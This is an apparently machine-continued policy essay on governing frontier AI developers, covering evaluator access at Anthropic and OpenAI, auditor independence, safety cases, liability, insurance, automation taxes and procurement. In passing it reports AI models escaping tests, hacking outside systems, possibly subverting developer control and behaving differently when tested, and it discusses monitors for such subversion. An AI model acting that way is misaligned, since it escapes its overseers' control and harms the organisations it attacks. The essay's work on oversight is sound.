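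The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research, though their statement announced no pause. The companies would probably have kept the methods secret even without government pressure. Security researchers normally give people time to repair a flaw before publishing it, and the companies would face enormous legal risk if they helped thieves break into banks. They also gave up little revenue by keeping the methods secret, because they could not openly sell a method of attack. Neither company fell behind the other, since both withheld their findings.

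In November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had exercised a more expensive kind of restraint by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay. He also promised an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

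Delaying training by six weeks gives up part of Anthropic's lead if rivals are only months behind, so the delay is better evidence of principle than the cryptography decision. But Anthropic benefits from looking responsible while it asks for new laws, and outsiders can't tell how soon the model would otherwise have been ready. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is more convincing, because the government was pressing it to agree and the refusal put other sales at risk. That dispute was about who could use a finished model and for what, while the training delay was about when to build the next one. Amodei gave no sign that Anthropic might decide not to build it.

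### When a company asks and then ignores the answer

Staff can ask whether a capability should exist without affecting the decision. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses "ethics suppression" to mean ethical review that exists formally but has little practical influence. It distinguishes this from ethics washing, in which a company adopts principles mainly to look responsible. With ethics suppression, the reviewers may be sincere and the company may never have decided to ignore them. They lose influence because decisions come too quickly or nobody has the authority to stop a launch.

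Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements and reports of internal disputes. He found similar problems at all four. Reviewers had less authority and found it harder to raise objections with senior managers, the rush to launch left less time for discussion, and responsibility was scattered among teams. He concludes that stronger competition can weaken ethical oversight even at companies with well-established procedures.

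This account is believable, and it fits OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in April 2025, when the company put users' approval ahead of its expert testers' doubts. But the study can't establish how often this happens or whether competition causes it. All four companies were competing with each other and already known for disputes, such as the departure of AI ethics researchers from Google and safety-related resignations at OpenAI. Frimpong had no similar company under less competitive pressure to compare them with, and public documents rarely record an objection that managers quietly accepted. A stronger test would use records that only the companies have to count the objections reviewers raised, and how many of them changed a product, before and after a rival's major launch.

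### What the law can require of directors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh more than profit, but this duty rarely obliges them to reject a product. Under Delaware law, which governs the company, a court will generally accept the directors' decision if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could approve.

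The law also limits who can sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. Someone harmed by a product can't, though they may be able to sue the company over the injury. Only shareholders can, and at a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the value Anthropic reached on its first day of trading, $2 million would buy about a millionth of the company. A campaigning fund could easily afford enough shares to sue, but it would struggle to win.

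Anthropic's trust has more practical power because it generally elects most of the board. Under the safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a risk report themselves. But if their argument for going ahead relies heavily on rivals creating the same danger anyway, both the board and the trust must agree. The trust can also demand an outside review. This is a useful check on the excuse that race models predict companies will use, but it does not apply to a product that poses no catastrophic risk.

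When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that, on questions of safety and security, its directors would consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI can stop a release. On paper, the directors' duty is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. But it covers only safety and security, so a director who thought a product safe but bad for society would still have to weigh that harm against profit.

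Google's parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation, but its directors can still turn down a profitable product if they believe this serves the company in the long run. Courts seldom overrule such judgements. A company's legal form may therefore matter less than who appoints its directors and what they believe.

### Whether the choice belongs to elected governments

Developers have a serious reply to critics who say they don't ask broad enough questions. A few executives in San Francisco have no mandate to decide how many jobs a society should automate, or whether adults may have sexual conversations with a machine. If they decided these things for a billion users, many of the same critics would object to their power. Altman made a short version of this argument in his remark about moral police. Anthropic makes a similar argument about safety, writing that the best arrangement is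 probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers.

Amodei writes that AI's risks depend on the choices of the people who build it and of "the societies that govern it". In November he proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. All five concern safety or speed, and none would require a developer or a government to decide whether a capability serves a legitimate purpose. If companies expect governments to decide this, they should include a process for it in their own proposals.

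A developer also can't avoid choosing in the meantime, because its staff decide every week which tasks a model will practise, long before legislators hear of the result. The experts in the Delphi study assigned the most responsibility for AI's risks to developers and governing bodies such as regulators, and thought users and the public were the most vulnerable. Governments may also want a capability for themselves, as the Pentagon dispute showed, so leaving the decision to them does not guarantee that anyone will consider the people the capability could be used against.

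A company can more reasonably leave others to decide whether a capability should exist if they could reverse the company's choice. A legislature can ban sexual chatbots after they go on sale, although some users will already have been harmed, but it can't undo the publication of a method of breaking encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their methods secret in December and informed the government, so officials still had a choice to make.

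## What outside evaluators and auditors can check

For years, outsiders mostly had to rely on what developers said about their own safety work. In the autumn of 2026, after several companies' models had escaped their tests and broken into other organisations' computers, Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House each announced plans for outside checks.

Outside evaluators can check the model, the company's conduct or the purpose of the product. If an AI agent calls people who owe money, for example, a test of the model would show whether it threatens debtors or lies to them about the law. An audit of conduct would show whether staff ran the tests they had promised and what managers did about bad results. Evaluators assessing the product's purpose would consider whether anyone should build a machine that can call debtors all day at almost no cost.

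### From scope to report

The developer and the evaluators first agree on what to examine. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams use their own methods to test the model in areas such as long unsupervised tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

Outside evaluators and AI companies also have to agree on access. A team that receives only a finished model can test how it behaves, but it could learn much more from the company's records. To review an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research, METR used five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In a 2025 pilot, METR also interviewed key employees.

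METR's first assessment inside OpenAI will cover the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, according to the plan quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR can experiment with copies of the model saved at different stages, read records of the model's behaviour in training, and look for failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. Before METR or any other assessor publishes a report, the developer usually reads it and can ask for the removal of confidential details.

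A bad evaluation result carries no fixed penalty. The developer may retrain the model, add safeguards, postpone the release or continue as planned. Often its main reason to act is the damage that publication would do, so assessors need to be able to publish problems as well as find them. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping tests it had promised, and would lose $20 million of business if customers found out. If assessors have an 80% chance of noticing and then a 50% chance of publishing the finding, the expected loss is $8 million, which is less than the developer saves. If the chance of publication rises to 80%, the expected loss is $12.8 million, which is more than it saves.

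### The arrangements of late 2026

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, records and staff | The accord does not define it |
| Who pays | METR raises its own funds; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI pays for its computing | Each company hires its own auditor |
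| Who can edit or delay a report | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can seek redactions and delays | The accord has no publication rules; auditors report to a board committee |
| Can an outsider stop a release? | No | No, but Transluce can go to a board committee that can | No |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes furthest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access and would publish their results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six have desks and computers at the company.

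Three weeks later METR published its first findings under this arrangement. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the team could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

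That is a good reason to redact the evidence, though also a convenient one. A method that doubles the speed of research would be valuable to rivals, and publishing it could speed up the race. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts can't check whether they would have chosen METR's. They have to rely on METR's judgement and independence.

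In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's employee-like access. The agreements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, offer less access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what he promised, and Mowshowitz thinks it may satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's pledge.

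The four assessors have different tasks and terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove evidence because it is confidential, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

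Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an outside evaluator's terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if those results are the most worrying. But it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can stop a release.

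The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies in less detail. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no legal duties, although it mentions that future laws might adopt these measures. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei said it was only "a start".

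In December the companies added deadlines, agreeing to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. They set no deadline for an auditor to finish, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it knows whether its controls work.

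### Who chooses the auditor

Amodei argues for embedded evaluators partly by pointing to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines. He instead compares Amodei's plan to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

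American bank examiners are a good precedent for evaluators who work inside a company, but they have more authority than METR. They can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice and fine it if it refuses. A bank can't replace its examiners, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. However, METR can publish its conclusions, while American rules keep most bank examination findings confidential.

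Supervisors don't always use the legal authority they have. Better access would not have solved the supervision problem at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Karpf also worries about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators do similar work alongside its employees for a fifth as much, he expects them eventually to apply for jobs at the company they are evaluating. If they earn as much as its employees, the money will probably come from people who have invested in the industry. METR may be better placed than he fears, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But funding doesn't remove personal loyalties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*,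 quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

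Anthropic's deal with the consulting firm Accenture raises a sharper conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in Accenture's work as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. By Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

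An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that paying auditors from a common fund could make audits more reliable. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the funding alone mattered. Factory emissions are also easier to remeasure than a model's tendency to deceive, and AI probably has too few qualified auditors for random assignment.

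Industry funding doesn't always compromise oversight. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its money from fees those banks pay. A bank must pay whether or not it likes the findings, and it can't hire a more lenient examiner instead. By contrast, the White House accord lets each AI company choose its own auditor.

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, broadly agrees with Karpf. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* is about how to make AI developers' decisions serve the public interest. But even an overseer not chosen by the industry would need access inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's July incident, which began much earlier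 in development. A developer may use a dangerous model internally long before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is becoming an embedded evaluator, but its reasoning is sound and compatible with Karpf's. A government could choose the inspectors, protect them from dismissal and place them inside the company. That would require a law, and Amodei has asked governments to make other frontier companies accept embedded evaluators. A law that let each company pick its own evaluators would address Apollo's concern but not Karpf's.

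Outside access also creates a security risk, because each outside team gives thieves another possible way in. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used for public AI models and had later probed its computer systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to screen evaluators and limit what they see. But developers can also cite security to avoid an embarrassing question, so Transluce's right to publish refusals is especially useful.

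### Asking what a system is for

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer breaks this conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can look for the weakest one. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI follows a similar pattern. Mowshowitz quotes four of its claims: training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, strong tests did not produce such behaviour, models did not attempt it during internal use, and monitors could have detected any reasoning behind it.

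Until somebody has tested the monitors, a clean record is weak evidence that a model hasn't attempted subversion. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 20% chance that it has, and the monitors find nothing. If the monitors would have caught an attempt half the time, the chance falls only to about 11%. If they would have caught it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%.

A safety case could raise the question of what a system is for, because a reviewer has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A small chance of helping criminals might be acceptable in a system that finds new antibiotics but not in one that writes advertisements. To weigh the risk against the benefit, the reviewer needs to know the system's purpose and how much good it is likely to do. But the developer writes the case and chooses the stated use. A careful case for the debt-collection agent could show that it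 never lies or threatens anyone, but leave out whether debtors would be better off without it. OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases do not require developers to weigh risk against benefit.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assurance from auditing, which it describes as mostly a search for failures after a system is in use. Assurance also examines how people designed and built the system, and can begin while they can still change it. The paper's method covers every stage from the "value proposition", the case for building the system at all, to monitoring it in use.

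Assessors first work out who is responsible for what at each stage. They question leaders, designers, developers, the people who deploy the system, its users and the communities it affects. They then compare the answers, data and test results with a rubric of good practice, and write a report that recommends improvements. For the debt-collection agent, they might ask managers what problem it solves and how they would know whether it had worked, then ask debtors, who would rarely have a say in an ordinary test of the model, whether they agree.

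Kim and colleagues tried the method on a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The trials uncovered problems specific to each system, and the researchers found early evidence that the method was comprehensive and usable in different organisations. But they ran both trials themselves, and they say larger and longer studies are still needed. The trials also don't show that an assessment of purpose can persuade an organisation to abandon a system it wants.

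Both trial systems had a fairly clear purpose. A housing official can say which families the tool should help, and an assessor can check whether it does. A frontier model might help both doctors and fraudsters, so it has no single purpose to score. The method would work better for a particular product built on the model, or for a decision to train one ability, such as persuasion. Even then, assessors could disagree about how to weigh a lender's savings against a debtor's distress. But the assessment would at least require the company to state its reasons before it had spent most of the money.

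### Concealment, promises and the choice of what to build

Embedded evaluators are most useful when someone inside a company already knows about a problem. According to Basu, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator with access to staff and records might have seen those warnings. Under its present terms, Apollo could not publish what employees said unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. But if OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its findings. Executives could still ignore a warning, but they would find it harder to hide.

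Evaluators can also expose a broken promise, sometimes before they have tested anything. Altman had promised employee-level access, but Transluce said in its first announcement that its access was not comparable. Readers could see the difference because both the promise and the terms of access were public.

Outside evaluators and auditors can check much less when a company has made no promise. Google has dropped its public list of forbidden purposes, for example, so auditors of its conduct could find nothing wrong with a weapons project. METR's work at Anthropic has a similar limit. It gave the public better evidence that AI research was speeding up, which could help a legislature decide what to do, but METR could not decide for Anthropic whether to keep building the systems responsible for the speedup.

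## Using liability, insurance, taxes and public purchasing to change what pays

A government can influence what a developer builds by changing how much each option earns. Before assigning researchers to a capability, a company's managers might estimate its value roughly like this:

expected profit = sales − costs − taxes + subsidies − (chance of harm × chance of having to pay × damages)

Suppose a capability would earn $50 million after costs and has a 10% chance of doing $100 million of damage. The company would expect to keep all $50 million if victims could never win in court, but only $40 million if they always won full damages. A $10 million tax would also reduce its expected profit to $40 million, but the company would pay it whether or not anything went wrong. Insurance replaces the possible damages with a premium the company pays in advance. A public agency's promise to buy a different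 capability doesn't change the expected profit from this one, but it makes the alternative more attractive.

### Two paths with unknown dangers

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares several of these tools for the case where nobody yet knows which technology is harmful. The model has two technologies and two periods. In each period, a fixed number of scientists split between the technologies, and a technology with more scientists is more likely to advance. Industries differ in which technology suits them better, and each then adopts whichever is worth more to it.

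Either technology may turn out to be harmful, and people can find out only by using it. Suppose each starts with a 40% chance of being harmful. If half of all industries use B for a period and no harm appears, that is reassuring but not conclusive, and the chance falls to 25%:

(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 0.25

Suppose each advance adds 10 to a technology's value, and a harmful technology does 15 in damage. If A is harmful, it is worth −5 after one advance (10 − 15), so people should stop using it. After two advances, it is worth 5 (20 − 15), so they should use it despite the harm.

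Gans therefore finds that the best response to a harmful technology can be more research on it. If A is harmful and has advanced once, another success is worth 5. If B has not advanced and has a 40% chance of being harmful, a first success there is worth 10 − 6, or 4, so A should get more of the scientists. If B's chance of harm is only 20%, a first success is worth 7 and B should get more.

Gans then considers what a government should do once A has proved harmful. The table applies his formulas to the same numbers, with B worth 10 before any harm and still 25% likely to be harmful. The net benefit is the average across all industries, after subtracting expected harm.

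| Rule | Industries using A if it improves | Net benefit if A improves | Net benefit if A does not improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 67% | 3.96 | 0.47 |
| Ban on using A | 0% | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| Tax equal to A's harm | 33% | 4.17 | 3.13 |
| Liability, up to what the technology earned | 40% | 4.23 | 3.13 |
| Unlimited liability | 44% | 4.24 | 3.13 |

If A does not improve, the ban, the tax and liability all stop people from using it. But the ban would also keep an improved A off the market, so nobody has a reason to improve it. Banning only the research is worse still, because people keep using the harmful version.

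Liability does better than the tax because it makes industries consider the harm B might cause. The government can tax only known harm, so under the tax, industries using B pay nothing and ignore the 25% chance that it is dangerous too. Under liability they expect to pay if harm appears, so more of them choose the improved A. In this example, though, the advantage is tiny. Letting industries use A if they pay for the harm matters much more than whether they pay through a tax or through liability.

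### Where the ranking breaks down

The ranking depends on the harm being moderate. If A did damage of 25, even the improved version would be worth −5, and Gans accepts that very high harm strengthens the case for a ban. His main model also assumes that harm stays the same as the technology improves. That is doubtful for AI, because a model that is better at finding security flaws can also do more damage with them. If harm grows in proportion to a technology's value, further research can't turn a harmful technology into a worthwhile one.

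In the model, people learn about harm by using a technology and can then switch freely to another. AI developers, however, can discover some dangers in the laboratory, which makes testing before release more valuable. Switching is also not always possible, because a method of breaking encryption can't be withdrawn once it is published.

Someone also has to investigate whether a product causes harm. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus study a company that can investigate its product early, but only by taking people away from development, and a regulator that can investigate only after the launch. Ideally, whichever can investigate more cheaply would do most of the investigating. But Figueroa and colleagues find that the fines and bans that lead a regulator to make the right decisions leave the company with no reason to investigate.

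Suppose a product earns 100, the fine for proven harm is 60, and the regulator allows the product if nobody has proved anything. An investigation can only cost the company money. If the regulator could ban the product without proof, the company might investigate to keep it on sale, provided the fine left it some profit. A smaller fine can therefore produce more information. The analysis is mainly about products that a company can't easily change, such as asbestos, so it applies less well when a developer could retrain a model to remove the fault.

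### A company that cannot pay for the damage

Liability fails more seriously when the damage far exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a start-up whose assets would sell for $200 million is choosing between two products. An AI laboratory assistant would earn $60 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of helping someone do $50 billion of damage. A hospital scheduling tool would earn $40 million a year and harm nobody.

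The assistant's expected harm is $500 million a year, but its victims could collect at most $200 million from the company. The company's expected liability is 1% of that, or $2 million a year. It therefore compares $58 million with $40 million and builds the assistant, at a net loss to society of $440 million a year.

The company also has little reason to take precautions. A filter that cost $10 million a year and halved the danger would reduce the expected harm by $250 million, but would save the company only $1 million. A court can't solve this with a larger award, because the company would already lose everything it had.

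Compulsory insurance could change both decisions. If the company had to carry $2 billion of cover, the insurer would charge at least 1% of that, or $20 million, plus its own costs. The scheduling tool would then earn more than the assistant. If the insurer halved the premium for a company with the filter, the filter would pay for itself. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the filter worked, the premium would stay the same, and the insured company would have even less reason to buy the filter than an uninsured one, a problem economists call moral hazard. The policy would leave $48 billion of the damage uncovered, so it would do more to prevent the disaster than to compensate the victims.

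A government could instead require the company to set aside $2 billion of its own money. This avoids moral hazard, since the company would bear the loss itself, but a company that borrowed the money at 9% and earned 4% on it would lose $100 million a year, five times the basic premium. A company as rich as Anthropic could easily raise $2 billion but the start-up could not, so a reserve large enough to matter would help the richest developers keep out smaller rivals.

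The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe. If the laboratory assistant had a 20% chance each year of causing a minor accident, $100 million in extra damages per accident would cost the company an average of $20 million a year, and it could afford to pay. This works only if smaller accidents happen before the catastrophe, and if a court can judge how close they came to causing one.

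The American nuclear industry combines insurance with shared liability. Each large reactor must by law have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But the law also limits the industry's total liability, which helps nuclear power compete by leaving the public with the risk of larger losses.

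### What the courts have settled so far

On 14 October 2026, eight American states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI that share much of the same wording. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines these suits and five complaints that private plaintiffs brought around the same time. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and other people who say chatbots harmed them, announced three negligence suits that week, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

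California's courts have combined a group of earlier cases in which users or their families say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of rushing the product to market without adequate safety tests. If such claims succeed, developers will have a stronger financial reason to test for these harms before launch.

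It is unclear whether product liability claims against AI companies will succeed. Strict product liability, which can make a producer pay for a defect even if it was careful, traditionally applies to products and not services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". In 2025, a Florida judge let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits. The National Law Review says the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still an open question whether a chatbot is a product.

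Plaintiffs also have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult because many things influence a suicide. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the American constitution's protection of free speech covers what chatbots write, which would probably defeat most of these claims.

In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence may be fair here, but if courts generally excuse companies for what they didn't know, companies may save money by monitoring their users less closely.

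The number of AI lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, with a 137% increase in the last year, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Carrier Management (2026). The figures come from Testudo, which insures AI risks and so benefits if businesses worry about them. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases and copyright claims 11.2%.

Cases like these may affect how companies obtain training data more than which abilities they train. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, but a developer can avoid a similar claim by buying the books and training the same model. Policyholder Pulse's list of recent AI cases includes one that is more relevant to what companies build, a class action alleging that Workday's hiring software discriminates. If sellers have to pay for biased decisions, it becomes more profitable to make fairer software or to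 stop automating those decisions.

### Insurers are excluding AI

For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, reports that this is changing. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts many American insurers' standard forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. With the broadest exclusion, a company's general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage or harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI.

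Insurers have good reason to be cautious, since one AI error can produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss each year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and any failure affects all of them, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one.

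Nobody knows yet how many insurers are using the exclusions. Carrier Management reports that the insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for some policies, including those that protect company directors. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) finds that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies have not bought a special AI policy, and adds that many have lost cover anyway. Kenneally's company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she benefits if insurers want to cover those risks.

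Some insurers offer policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out if a system becomes less accurate than it was when Armilla assessed it. Insurers can reward safety this way because they have an earlier test result to compare the system's performance with. But Fenwick, a law firm, says that insurers more often exclude AI than expressly cover it.

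Insurers have little experience with AI claims to help them set prices. The head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, says there has been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Without many claims, an insurer can't easily tell which precautions deserve a discount.

Cheap insurance might mainly encourage businesses to use more AI. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 companies over 300 days, with a language model making the companies' decisions. By the end, 84% of companies were using AI when they could buy insurance and 75% when they couldn't. An average of 1.3 companies went bankrupt with insurance available and 4.3 without it. The simulation held moral hazard constant, so it can't show whether insured companies would become careless.

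The new exclusions could make some buyers more careful. A hospital that must bear the whole loss from an AI error may refuse to buy the system or insist that the developer accept responsibility in the contract.

### Whether American taxes favour automation

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the government already encourages companies to use machines instead of workers. They estimate that taxes took between 25.5% and 33.5% of the income from labour, but only about 10% of the income from equipment and software in the 2010s. A 2017 tax law cut the rate on equipment and software to about 5%. Companies can therefore sometimes save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no more productive. The economists calculate that moving to the best combination of tax rates would raise employment by about 4%.

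That diagnosis still fits American law. The 2017 law let companies deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, but that benefit began to shrink in 2023. In July 2025, Congress permanently restored it and again let companies immediately deduct domestic research costs, including software development.

For AI, the immediate deduction matters less than payroll taxes. A company that buys servers for $100 million saves $21 million in tax in the first year. Under the ordinary schedule it would save the same amount over several years, which is worth about $18 million today at 9% interest, so the rule makes the servers only about 3% cheaper. A business that pays for AI by the token could already deduct the cost at once, just as it deducts wages. But employers and workers together pay 15.3% of most wages in Social Security and Medicare taxes, and nobody pays those taxes on the fees for an AI agent.

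Lower payroll taxes would reduce this bias, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue. A tax on automation would require officials to decide which software counts as automation, even though the same coding agent can replace one programmer and help another. Acemoglu and his co-authors see such a tax as useful mainly if the government can't correct the tax rates on labour and capital.

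### Subsidised computing and promised purchases

Several Chinese cities subsidise computing for AI companies, and Beijing has committed 100 million yuan a year. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses an economic model to examine who benefits from such subsidies. In it, a developer sells access to its AI model to two competing firms. The firms pay to adapt the AI model with their own data, as a legal software company might, and then sell the result to consumers.

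In a model of two competing firms, computing subsidies help consumers only when computing and data preparation are already fairly cheap. Policies that encourage price competition help only when those costs are high. Lower prices reduce the firms' profit on each sale, which gives them less reason to improve their products. Policies that encourage competition on quality, such as action against misleading claims, always help consumers in the model, though they reduce the firms' profits.

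The subsidy fails where computing costs are the biggest obstacle, which is awkward for a government that wants to help struggling firms. As computing gets cheaper, subsidies may begin to work. But Qian and colleagues measure only what consumers gain from the products they buy, and a general subsidy could make AI better for its users but worse for everyone else. Such a subsidy also supports whatever already sells, unless officials reserve the money for particular uses.

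Public purchasing can create demand for abilities that the market neglects. In 1962, the US government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968, the average price had fallen from $50 to $2.33, and private customers were buying most of the output. Prices would probably have fallen anyway as manufacturers gained experience, but government orders gave them much of that experience.

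In an advance purchase commitment, the buyer promises to pay for something that isn't available yet. Governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which manufacturers could earn only by supplying doses. *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, reports that more than 150 million children received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Pneumococcal vaccination in those countries caught up with the global rate about five years faster than rotavirus vaccination, which had no such commitment. The diseases differ in other ways, so the commitment may not explain the whole gap. Some of the pneumococcal vaccines were also close to completion, so the case is better evidence about building factories than about inventing something new.

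A similar promise might work for AI that helps families claim housing benefit. Suppose a reliable tool would cost $30 million to develop and local agencies would pay $20 million for it in total. If the national government added $15 million once the agencies had adopted it, the developer would make a profit of $5 million. If the tool failed, the government would pay nothing. The government should pay only for continued use, because a developer could train a model to pass a fixed test without making it useful to claimants. Officials would still have to choose which problem to fund, but could leave the technical method to developers.

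### How strongly researchers respond

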